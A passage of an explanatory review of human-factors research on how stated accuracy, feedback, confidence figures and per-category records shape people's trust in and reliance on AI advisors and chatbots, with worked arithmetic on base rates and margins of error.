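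In the third experiment, the accuracy people had observed also affected how much they relied on the model. Every group saw the same predictions in the last 20 cases, 80% of them right, but people's willingness to switch to the model's prediction still depended on whether it had scored 55%, 80% or 100% in the first 20. Yin and colleagues did not report whether people became better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, and an overall accuracy score doesn't identify which predictions are wrong.

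### The user's own score

In the first experiment, all ten groups agreed with the model more often after the summary screen, including people who had read that it was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%. If they had simply compared the two figures, they should have relied on it less.

Yin and colleagues think people compared the model's score with their own. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done at least as well as the model, so seeing the scores gave nearly everyone a reason to defer to it. However, people who had read that the model was 90% accurate and then saw it score 55% did not clearly rely on it more, even if they had scored below 55% themselves. This part of the analysis was exploratory. Everyone saw both scores, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the model's score.

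The increase in reliance contrasts with Dietvorst and colleagues' results. Their participants became less willing to choose a model after seeing its results, even when it had beaten them. Those participants saw the size of every error, while Yin and colleagues' participants saw only one total for the model and one for themselves. Showing a total may avoid the loss of trust that comes from seeing individual errors. But Dietvorst and colleagues also made people commit to one forecaster for a whole series of forecasts, while Yin and colleagues let them decide case by case. That could also explain the difference.

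### When the test does not match the user's questions

The accuracy figures stated in the first experiment were true. Yin and colleagues built four models that scored 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% on 500 test cases but made identical predictions for the 40 cases in the experiment. Participants who relied more on the "95%" model were therefore giving more weight to the same advice, including the same mistakes. The extra reliance probably did little harm, because most participants were less accurate than the model, but it would have done harm if the model had been less accurate than they were.

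The same problem could affect a chatbot's users. Suppose a chatbot is right 98% of the time about common medicines and 60% of the time about unusual combinations. If 90% of the test questions concern common medicines, its stated accuracy will be about 94%. If 80% of the woman's questions concern unusual combinations, it will be right only about 68% of the time for her. In the earlier example, she skipped the call to her pharmacist only when she was more than 90% sure of the answer. The 94% figure is correct for the test questions, but it would lead her to stop calling, and about a third of the answers she acted on would be wrong.

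A provider that chooses the test can mislead users without inventing any results. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time and its provider tests it on ten sets of 50 questions, the best score will typically be about 88%. The provider could publish only that score.

Users' own experience is a useful check on such figures, but a short run of cases is also unreliable. A model that is right 80% of the time will get 14 or fewer out of 20 cases right about one time in five. Yin and colleagues recommend that designers explain this uncertainty so that people do not reject an accurate model after a poor start. They also suggest describing the data behind a stated figure, which would help users judge how closely the data match their questions.

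### Reading a number and living through a record

The "description-experience gap" is the difference between the choices people make after reading how likely something is and those they make after learning it from experience. *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust* (Chen, Mishler and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments that looked for this gap in the use of phishing detectors, which warn people about fraudulent emails. The researchers varied how reliable the detector was, whether they described its reliability, and whether participants received feedback.

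Feedback made users' trust better calibrated on both objective and subjective measures. Describing the phishing detector's reliability increased only subjective trust, and higher trust is not necessarily better calibrated. Participants' success at spotting phishing depended strongly on the detector's reliability, though the benefit of a better detector may have varied with task difficulty.

Feedback might affect people's choices more than an accuracy figure would, for several reasons. A user who learns which answers were wrong can look for what they have in common, which might help her tell right answers from wrong ones. She also finds out how often she was wrong herself, so she can judge whether 80% accuracy is good or bad for the task. And she has less reason to doubt results she saw than a claim by a company selling the product.

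Users can also misjudge an advisor's accuracy from experience. A short run may contain no errors, and users who give extra weight to recent outcomes keep changing their estimate even when the advisor's accuracy is steady. A well-chosen overall accuracy figure avoids both problems and should be a better guide to average accuracy, though users should learn more about when the advisor goes wrong from feedback.

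Stated accuracy figures may affect users' ratings more than their behaviour, but the evidence is mixed. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022), as in the phishing study, stated accuracy had a larger effect on self-reported trust (an effect size of 0.035) than on how often people switched to the model's answer (0.008). However, in the first speed-dating experiment, before the summary screen, the stated figure affected switching slightly more than ratings, possibly because those participants had no other information by which to judge the model.

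The evidence that feedback matters is stronger for chatbots. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, a model's record of right and wrong answers affected how often students followed it, but only if the students had learned the correct answers.

### Warning people about a weak advisor

A stated accuracy figure may be most useful when it is low. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, asked 545 Americans to detect lies in transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s television game show. Three contestants answered questions while claiming to be the same person, and only one was telling the truth. Participants read five transcripts and guessed who the real person was. They then saw GPT-4's guesses and could switch to them.

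GPT-4 had been right on 56% of a larger set of 132 transcripts, against 33% expected from guessing. Half the participants learned the 56% figure before choosing. The researchers selected transcripts so that the AI was right on one, two or three of each participant's five. The table shows each group's change from its first answers, in percentage points.

| AI's accuracy | Switched to the AI, figure hidden | Switched to the AI, figure disclosed | Final answers right, figure hidden | Final answers right, figure disclosed |
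|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | 26% (down 5) | 25% (up 0.4) |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | 38% (down 2) | 44% (up 2) |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | 48% (up 10) | 46% (up 10) |

Disclosing the advisors' overall accuracy made people's reliance more sensitive to it. Without this information, people switched about equally often to all three advisors. With it, they switched less often to the two less accurate ones.

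The effect on task performance is less clear. Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that the weakest advisor pulled people below their unaided level and that disclosing its accuracy prevented this. Without disclosure, the share of correct answers fell by a statistically significant 5 points after people saw the AI's guesses. With disclosure, it did not fall. But both groups finished with about a quarter of their answers right. Their first answers, given before they saw the AI's guesses, were right about 31% of the time in the group without disclosure and 25% in the group with it. That difference was not significant, so the group without disclosure could have started higher by chance and had more room to fall. In a direct comparison of final answers, disclosure made a significant difference only for the 40% advisor.

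People who knew that the AI had got only one of the five answers right still switched to its answer in 14% of cases. They may have believed they had found the correct answer, although knowing the figure did not let them identify it. The study did not separately measure how well people could tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

Participants had a different problem with the best advisor, which was right 60% of the time. Their first answers on those transcripts were right about 37% of the time, so they could have raised their score to 60% by always accepting the AI's guess. They finished on 46% to 48%, and knowing the AI's accuracy did not help. Their average confidence in their own guesses was about 60%, so they must have thought the advisor was no better than they were. As in the speed-dating experiments, knowing an advisor's accuracy seems to be most useful to people who also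 know their own accuracy.

Disclosing the 60% accuracy figure may also have made no difference because it matched what participants already expected. Those who had not seen the figure expected the AI to get about three of the five right, whichever advisor they had. Figures of 20% and 40% contradicted that expectation. Users who expect more from current models might react to 60% as these participants reacted to 40%.

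The experiment was also an unusually favourable test of stated accuracy, because the figure described the same five cases that participants were judging. A figure from a provider's own testing could never match a user's questions so closely.

### Disclosing one kind of error

*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* tested the effect of telling people an aid's false-alarm rate. Seventy people at a Canadian university looked for mines in sonar images, half of which contained one, using an aid that marked suspicious areas. The aid had two settings and was right on 83% of images in both. It gave false alarms on 12% of the images without a mine in one setting and on 24% in the other, where it missed fewer mines. Half the participants learned each setting's false-alarm rate before using it. Nobody received feedback on their decisions while using the aid.

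People who knew the rate trusted the aid more, even though the researchers had told them about its errors. The researchers gave the percentages as shares of all trials, but they were shares of only the half without mines, so participants would have expected twice as many false alarms as there were.

Disclosure also made people's behaviour more consistent. Participants who did not know the rate became more willing to report a mine when the aid gave more alarms, although mines were no more common, while those who knew it hardly changed. But those who knew the rate were not significantly better at telling images with mines from those without. The researchers describe the rise in trust as consistent with earlier work on making trust more appropriate. But participants were right on 84% of images in their second block without the aid, compared with 81% and 82% when they used it.

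The sonar aid also illustrates what an overall accuracy figure can hide. The table uses the number of errors in each block of 100 images.

| Aid's setting | Overall accuracy | Share of alarms that were right | Share of "no mine" results that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | 83% | 39 of 45 (87%) | 44 of 55 (80%) |
| More false alarms | 83% | 45 of 57 (79%) | 38 of 43 (88%) |

An operator deciding whether to believe an alarm needs the percentages in the third column. They would be far too high outside the laboratory if mines were rare. If only one image in 100 contained a mine, about 6% of alarms would be right in the first setting and 4% in the second. The aid would recognise mines as well as before, but nearly all its alarms would come from the 99 images without one. The researchers suggest that future studies show operators the probability that an alarm is right.

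### Explaining limitations to new users

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, studied what people should learn before using a medical AI. In October 2025, they showed 418 people in Britain an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each assessment came with a melanoma score, a reliability score, and a map of the areas that had influenced it. Participants rated their trust in every assessment and estimated its accuracy.

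All participants learned the system's overall accuracy during the introduction, so the study cannot show whether stating it helps. The rest of the introduction differed by group. One group saw no examples, while others saw confident assessments, unconfident ones or both. A fifth group saw both and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the result.

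People who learned about this weakness gave the system an average trust rating of 73 out of 100, compared with 67 in the group that saw no examples, and estimated its accuracy at 75% rather than 69%. Their calibration improved against some of the researchers' six measures of the system's performance but not against others. Showing confident rather than unconfident examples made no detectable difference.

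Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, but participants had little chance to learn because they never saw the correct diagnoses. The set of cases they received affected their ratings more than the introduction did. In every group, average trust was close to the share of correct assessments in the cases people saw, but Ventura and colleagues warn that this match may be a coincidence rather than a sign of good calibration. Participants' ratings did not simply repeat the overall accuracy figure they had been given. The study measured only ratings, not reliance or whether people would have made better decisions.

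### Records of an advisor that changes

A stated accuracy figure describes an advisor at one time, and the advisor may have improved or worsened since. Feedback might help users notice the change. In the experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues, trust fell even as an aid improved from 50% to 100% accuracy. A Dalhousie University blog post about the experiment, *most people dont trust automation and it gets worse*, offers two explanations. People may have decided early on that the aid was not worth checking, and the researchers gave them no direct feedback on performance. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) examines how such feedback affects people's self-confidence and their trust in automation whose reliability changes.

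A record of the aid's overall accuracy would have been a poor substitute for feedback in that experiment. If the aid's accuracy rose steadily from 50% to 100%, its overall accuracy at the end would have been 75%, even though it had stopped making mistakes by then.

Chatbots pose the same problem whenever a provider replaces the underlying model, and a longer record makes it worse. If the old model got 140 of 200 answers right and the new one is right 90% of the time, the overall accuracy figure will take 600 new answers to rise from 70% to 85%, and the provider may have changed the model again by then. Restarting the count with each version would solve this but leave little evidence at first. A new model that gets 18 of its first 20 answers right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

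### What a running total might add

When an advisor's accuracy is stable, a running total would keep a user from overreacting to a striking failure, as long as she paid attention to it. If a chatbot has been right 45 times in 60, another error lowers its overall accuracy from 75% to about 74%. A user who follows the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.2 would lower her own estimate from 75% to 60% after the same error.

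The evidence that people would use an overall accuracy record to judge an AI is indirect. When Lu and Yin revealed a model's overall accuracy after 20 cases, people's reliance on the model no longer clearly depended on how often they had agreed with it. Participants saw this figure once rather than as a running count, but the result shows that an overall figure can displace a misleading impression. Herold and colleagues showed participants eight outcomes at once, and participants went by the AI's success rate and largely ignored the order. With several hundred outcomes, however, people might mainly notice the streaks.

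A more basic difficulty is deciding which answers to count as right. The researchers in the experiments knew the right answers, but for most chatbot questions the interface would have to rely on the user, perhaps by asking her to mark each answer as good or bad. The counter would then count every error she missed as a right answer. In the earlier example, it would show 95% for a chatbot that was right 75% of the time. She might trust that figure more than her vague impression because it looks like a measurement.

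## Whether records for each kind of task or case do better

Suppose a chatbot answers questions about whether two medicines are safe to take together. Three quarters of the questions are about common medicines, and it gets 95% of those right. The rest are about unusual combinations, and it gets 55% of those right. Its overall accuracy is 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 55% = 85%. A pharmacy assistant who is right 70% of the time on both kinds of question can raise her accuracy to 85% by always following the chatbot. If she follows it only on common medicines and uses her own judgement for unusual combinations, she is right 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 70% = 88.75% of the time, and makes a quarter fewer errors than if she always followed it.

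She can work out this policy from a record for each kind of question, but not from the overall figure. The record raises her score only because she is better than the chatbot at one kind. If she were right 50% of the time about unusual combinations, she should prefer the chatbot's answer to her own on every question, and she would mainly use the record to decide when to ask a pharmacist.

### Showing people where an AI is weak

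*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested such breakdowns on 225 people. Participants spotted fake hotel reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. Some worked alone, and others saw the answers of a simulated AI that the researchers described as 90% accurate. Some of those who saw the answers also saw a note whenever a case belonged to a type the AI handled badly. They might read, for example, that the AI was 20% accurate for cases of that type. The AI got 19 of 20 ordinary cases right, but only 2 of 5 in one weak category and 1 of 5 in another.

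In the review and bird tasks, people who saw the notes were significantly more accurate than people who worked alone. They were not significantly more accurate overall than people who used the AI without the notes, so the evidence for the notes is weaker. Each group had only about 25 people. The notes helped most clearly with two woodpecker species that the AI usually confused. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people who worked alone, and the notes prevented this.

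The notes did not measurably change participants' accuracy on the reviews they described. This is surprising because every review was either real or fake, so a participant who read that the AI was 20% accurate could have been right 80% of the time by giving the opposite answer. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. The notes also did not change trust ratings in any of the three tasks.

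The 2023 study *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* describes a similar approach, teaching people where an AI errs before they start. The lesson raised accuracy by 5.4% in one task but had no effect on multiple-choice exam questions, where people working with GPT-3.5 scored about 75% with or without it. The AI alone was about 20 points more accurate than people alone on those questions, which the researchers think is one reason the lesson didn't help.

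Newer models leave even less room for this kind of gain. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared more than 420 people recruited online with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on questions from nine sources. The average individual was less accurate than the model on all nine, so a breakdown by source would have given that person reason to prefer the model's answer every time. It would still have shown when to consult an expert, since the model got 98% of one set of short factual questions right and 19% of a set of very hard academic ones.

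Users could learn an AI's weak areas from experience, but they may not keep track of which kinds of task it gets wrong. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people who saw more errors used the AI less. Whether the errors came on easy or hard tasks affected how well they expected the AI to perform, but did not significantly affect how much they used it.

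### How likely an alarm is to be right

A record can also separate cases by what the advisor recommended. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, give the example of an airport scanner that raises the alarm for 95% of bags containing a threat and stays silent for 95% of bags without one. If 1 bag in 100 contains a threat, then 10,000 bags would produce these results:

| Scanner | Threat | No threat | Total | Share of results that are right |
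|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 495 | 590 | 16% |
| No alarm | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 | 99.9% |

The scanner classifies 95% of the bags correctly, but only 95 ÷ 590, or 16%, of its alarms are right. As with the sonar aid when mines are rare, most alarms come from cases without a threat. In general:

chance that an alarm is right = (hit rate × share of threats) ÷ (hit rate × share of threats + false-alarm rate × share of non-threats)

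The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot. If 5% of the combinations people ask about are dangerous, and the chatbot classifies 95% of both safe and dangerous ones correctly, its "safe" answers will be right 99.7% of the time and its "dangerous" answers only 50% of the time.

Du and colleagues tested which figures people can use. Sixty students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred while looking for a person in photos from simulated drones. They could see only one task at a time. An automated detector announced "Danger" when it found someone and otherwise stayed silent. Each student did 50 trials with a detector that was 74% accurate and 50 with one that was 90% accurate. The table gives results for the less accurate detector first.

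| Figures participants saw | Values shown | Accepted silence without checking the photos | Average score per trial, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 74%, then 90% | 47%, 80% | 10.6, 12.2 |
| Chance that an alarm is right, and that silence is right | 54% and 92%, then 78% and 97% | 84%, 91% | 11.0, 12.2 |
| Share of threats that set off the alarm, and share of safe scenes that did not | 87% and 69%, then 93% and 89% | 38%, 60% | 9.9, 11.4 |

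The last two rows describe the same detectors. To convert 87% and 69% into the more useful 54% and 92%, participants would have needed to apply Bayes' rule and to know that 30% of the scenes contained a threat, which the researchers did not tell them.

People who saw the chance that each result was right accepted the detector's silence more often, which was sensible. When the less accurate detector was silent, it had missed a threat in only 2 of 26 cases. A correct response was worth at most 5 points, so checking could gain at most about 0.4 points on average, and it took time away from the joystick task. When that detector gave an alarm, it was wrong in 11 of 24 cases, so checking could gain up to 2.3 points on average. This group accepted its alarms without checking 18% of the time, compared with about 32% in the other groups, but the difference was not significant.

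Participants who saw the detection rates scored significantly lower than both other groups. Those who saw the chance that each result was right did not score significantly higher than those who saw only overall accuracy. The more detailed figures changed what people did, but average trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

### Accuracy on similar cases

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, August 2025) directly compared an overall accuracy figure with figures for individual cases. In the experiment, 272 Americans judged whether people in census data earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice cases, they judged 40 more for a bonus and learned after each whether they had been right. Most had help from a statistical model that was 80% accurate, and some also saw information about its strengths and weaknesses.

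The researchers trained another model to predict when the income model would be wrong. It sorted people into groups with similar characteristics, and participants saw how often the income model had been right about the relevant group. For example, the screen might show 80% accuracy overall and 82.5% for similar people. Other participants saw the income model's own confidence in each prediction.

The model was wrong in eight of the 40 paid cases. The researchers chose these eight so that the case figures were below 80% in four of them, a useful warning, and misleadingly high in the other four. The table shows how much each display multiplied the odds that people followed the model, compared with showing its prediction alone.

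| Information shown with the prediction | Average score | Model right | Model wrong, low case figure | Model wrong, high case figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Confidence in this prediction | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

The overall figure seems to have made people slightly more willing to follow the model whether it was right or wrong, although the increases for wrong predictions were not statistically significant. The case figures helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones. People followed more of the right predictions and fewer of the wrong ones that came with a warning, but they also followed more of the wrong ones that came with a reassuring figure. Case figures therefore help less when they are more often reassuring about wrong answers.

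People without any AI scored 78.0%. Only the two groups shown figures for each case did significantly better, and both scored slightly above the 80% they would have got by always following the model. Behzad and colleagues conclude that showing the model's accuracy on similar people calibrates trust slightly better than showing its confidence, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the group shown confidence had the higher average score.

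### Confidence in a single answer

A confidence figure applies to the exact question the pharmacy assistant asked, but it is a forecast rather than a record. A stated confidence of 80% is useful as a probability only if about 80% of the answers given with that confidence turn out to be right.

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when an AI's confidence does not match its accuracy. Participants decided whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, with advice from a simulated AI that was always 70% accurate. Its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. There were two experiments with 126 people each. Participants in one got no feedback. In the other, during ten practice photos, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well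 calibrated, and showed them the correct answers and the AI's total score. Nobody got feedback on the 30 photos that followed.

| AI's average confidence | Noticed the mismatch, without and with help | Gain in accuracy from the AI, without and with help |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 29%, 76% | 6.5, 7.0 points |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | – | 11.9, 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 26%, 74% | 7.2, 8.0 points |

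When the AI's confidence differed from its accuracy by only 10 points, people lost more than a third of the benefit of its advice. An overconfident AI led them to accept more wrong advice, and an underconfident one led them to reject more right advice. Help made most people aware of the problem but did not significantly improve their results. Those who learned that the AI was overconfident accepted less of its advice, both right and wrong.

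These participants had been told the direction of the error, and subtracting 10 points from every stated confidence would have corrected it perfectly. But they also lost trust in the AI's predictions, which were as accurate as before. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) found that showing calibrated uncertainty instead of a model's raw confidence did not significantly improve reliance, so correcting the figures may not always change what users do.

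More practice with feedback can help. Li and Steyvers gave 200 people 50 trials. In each trial, people saw a brief display of coloured dots, an AI's judgement of which colour was more common, and the AI's stated confidence. They then decided whether the AI was right and immediately found out. The colours were equally common, so people could succeed only by learning what the confidence figures meant. The AI was right half the time.

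| What the AI's confidence was like | Judgements right, first 10 trials | Judgements right, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when the AI was wrong) | 42% | 69% |

To explain this learning, Li and Steyvers used a model based on odds. A stated confidence of 80% corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, because the AI should be right four times for every error. The model converts stated odds into the odds the user believes:

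believed odds = e^*b* × (stated odds)^*w*

Here *b* is the user's baseline trust, and raising it makes every answer seem more likely to be right. The other number, *w*, is how strongly the user responds to differences in confidence. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes the figures at face value, someone with *w* = 0 ignores them, and someone with a negative *w* treats high confidence as a bad sign. After each outcome, the user adjusts both numbers using a version of the delta rule.

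With the overconfident AI, average baseline trust fell from about 0.6 to −1.9, while sensitivity rose from about 0.6 to 2.8. When the AI stated 60% confidence, a user with those values would have put its chance of being right at about 70% at the start and 32% at the end. Nearly all such answers were wrong in this experiment, so the estimate moved in the right direction but was still too high.

The fitted model also suggests that people learned most from outcomes that exposed the AI's bias. When the AI was overconfident, wrong answers changed baseline trust more than right ones did, and the reverse was true when it was underconfident.

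People found reversed confidence much harder. In that group, 44% were right no more than 60% of the time over the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. Their average *w* ended near zero, so they had stopped using the confidence figures but had not learned to read them in reverse.

Real chatbots would be harder to learn from. An ideal observer could have used the confidence figures in this experiment to judge correctly whether an answer was right 97% of the time. The internal confidence of the older language models that Steyvers and colleagues tested predicted this much less well, and chatbot users rarely get immediate feedback.

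Even a useful confidence figure helps only if the user can improve on a doubtful answer. Xu and colleagues found that on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, the model was right 37.7% of the time and unaided people were right 28.4% of the time. Across all the questions, using human and AI confidence to choose whose answer to accept raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, although people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions. The model's confidence was too similar for right and wrong answers to identify those questions.

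### Warnings about misplaced trust

An interface could warn users when they seem to trust the advisor too much or too little, instead of leaving them to interpret figures. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested this with people managing simulated missions for uncrewed vehicles. Participants whose trust was inappropriate saw a message telling them to take their time and check the displayed information carefully. These warnings did not make people better at accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, but showing more of the reasoning behind the advice did.

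Other interventions based on trust have worked. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* cites an earlier system that improved team performance by displaying cues when it detected over-trust or under-trust. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), doctors diagnosed 30 fictional patients, and other participants answered 30 school science questions. After each one, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in a simulated AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

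When a participant's trust was above 8, the AI's next answer came with reasons why it might be wrong. This reduced over-reliance in those moments by 10% to 23%, depending on the task. When trust was below 5, the answer came with reasons in its favour, which reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31%. Showing either kind of explanation every time helped less.

These explanations gave people something specific to consider about the case, whereas the warnings in the vehicle missions only told them to be careful. That cannot be the whole difference, because Srinivasan and Thomason also found that a forced ten-second pause reduced over-reliance when trust was high. Making people pause may work better than advising them to. The studies also used different tasks and triggers for intervening. Srinivasan and Thomason intervened whenever trust was very high or low, without establishing that it was misplaced.

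Either method would be hard to use in ordinary chatbots. Srinivasan and Thomason could not reliably infer people's trust from their behaviour, so an interface would have to keep asking users how much they trust the chatbot. It would also need a good estimate of the chatbot's accuracy on each question to detect misplaced trust.

### Narrower categories have fewer cases

The woman with the tablets would learn most from a record of questions just like hers. Accuracy on all questions is less relevant than accuracy on medical questions, which is less relevant than accuracy on painkillers taken with blood-pressure tablets. But each narrower category contains fewer past answers. The usual 95% margin of error for an accuracy *p* measured on *n* independent cases is

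margin of error = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Ten times as many cases make the margin only about 3.2 times smaller, as the table shows for a record of 80%. The simple formula would extend the range for ten cases beyond 100%, so the last column uses a method that avoids this.

| Record | Margin of error | Plausible range for true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 right out of 10 | ±25 points | 49% to 94% |
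| 80 right out of 100 | ±8 points | 71% to 87% |
| 800 right out of 1,000 | ±2.5 points | 77% to 82% |

Ten cases can still reveal a large difference. Suppose the pharmacy assistant follows the chatbot on a type of question only if it got at least 8 of the last 10 right. If the chatbot's true accuracy on that type is 95%, she will wrongly reject it about 1% of the time, and if it is 55%, she will wrongly accept it about 10% of the time. She would need far more cases to detect a smaller difference, about 250 of each type for a good chance of distinguishing 85% from 75%.

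Dividing a record into many categories also produces striking results by chance. If a chatbot is 80% accurate on every topic and the display divides 200 answers equally among 20 topics, about two topics will show 10 out of 10 and two or three will show 6 or fewer. A user who noticed those topics would again be judging the chatbot by a few memorable cases, but with figures that look official.

Researchers face the same shortage of cases. Xu and colleagues combined three sets of questions about deception because each was too small to base a separate rule on for choosing between human and AI answers. Useful categories are also hard to find with plenty of data. Behzad and colleagues had records for nearly 200,000 people, yet their second model was only 66% accurate at telling the income model's right predictions from its wrong ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

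A compromise is to combine each category's record with the overall one, giving the overall record less influence as the category grows:

category estimate = (right answers in category + *k* × overall accuracy) ÷ (cases in category + *k*)

The overall record counts as *k* cases, and *k* should be smaller when accuracy varies a lot between categories. Suppose a chatbot is 80% accurate overall and *k* is 20, so the overall record counts as 16 correct answers out of 20. If the chatbot has answered 4 of 10 questions about drug interactions correctly, the display would show (4 + 16) ÷ 30, or 67%. If it has answered 40 of 100 correctly, the display would show 56 ÷ 120, or 47%.
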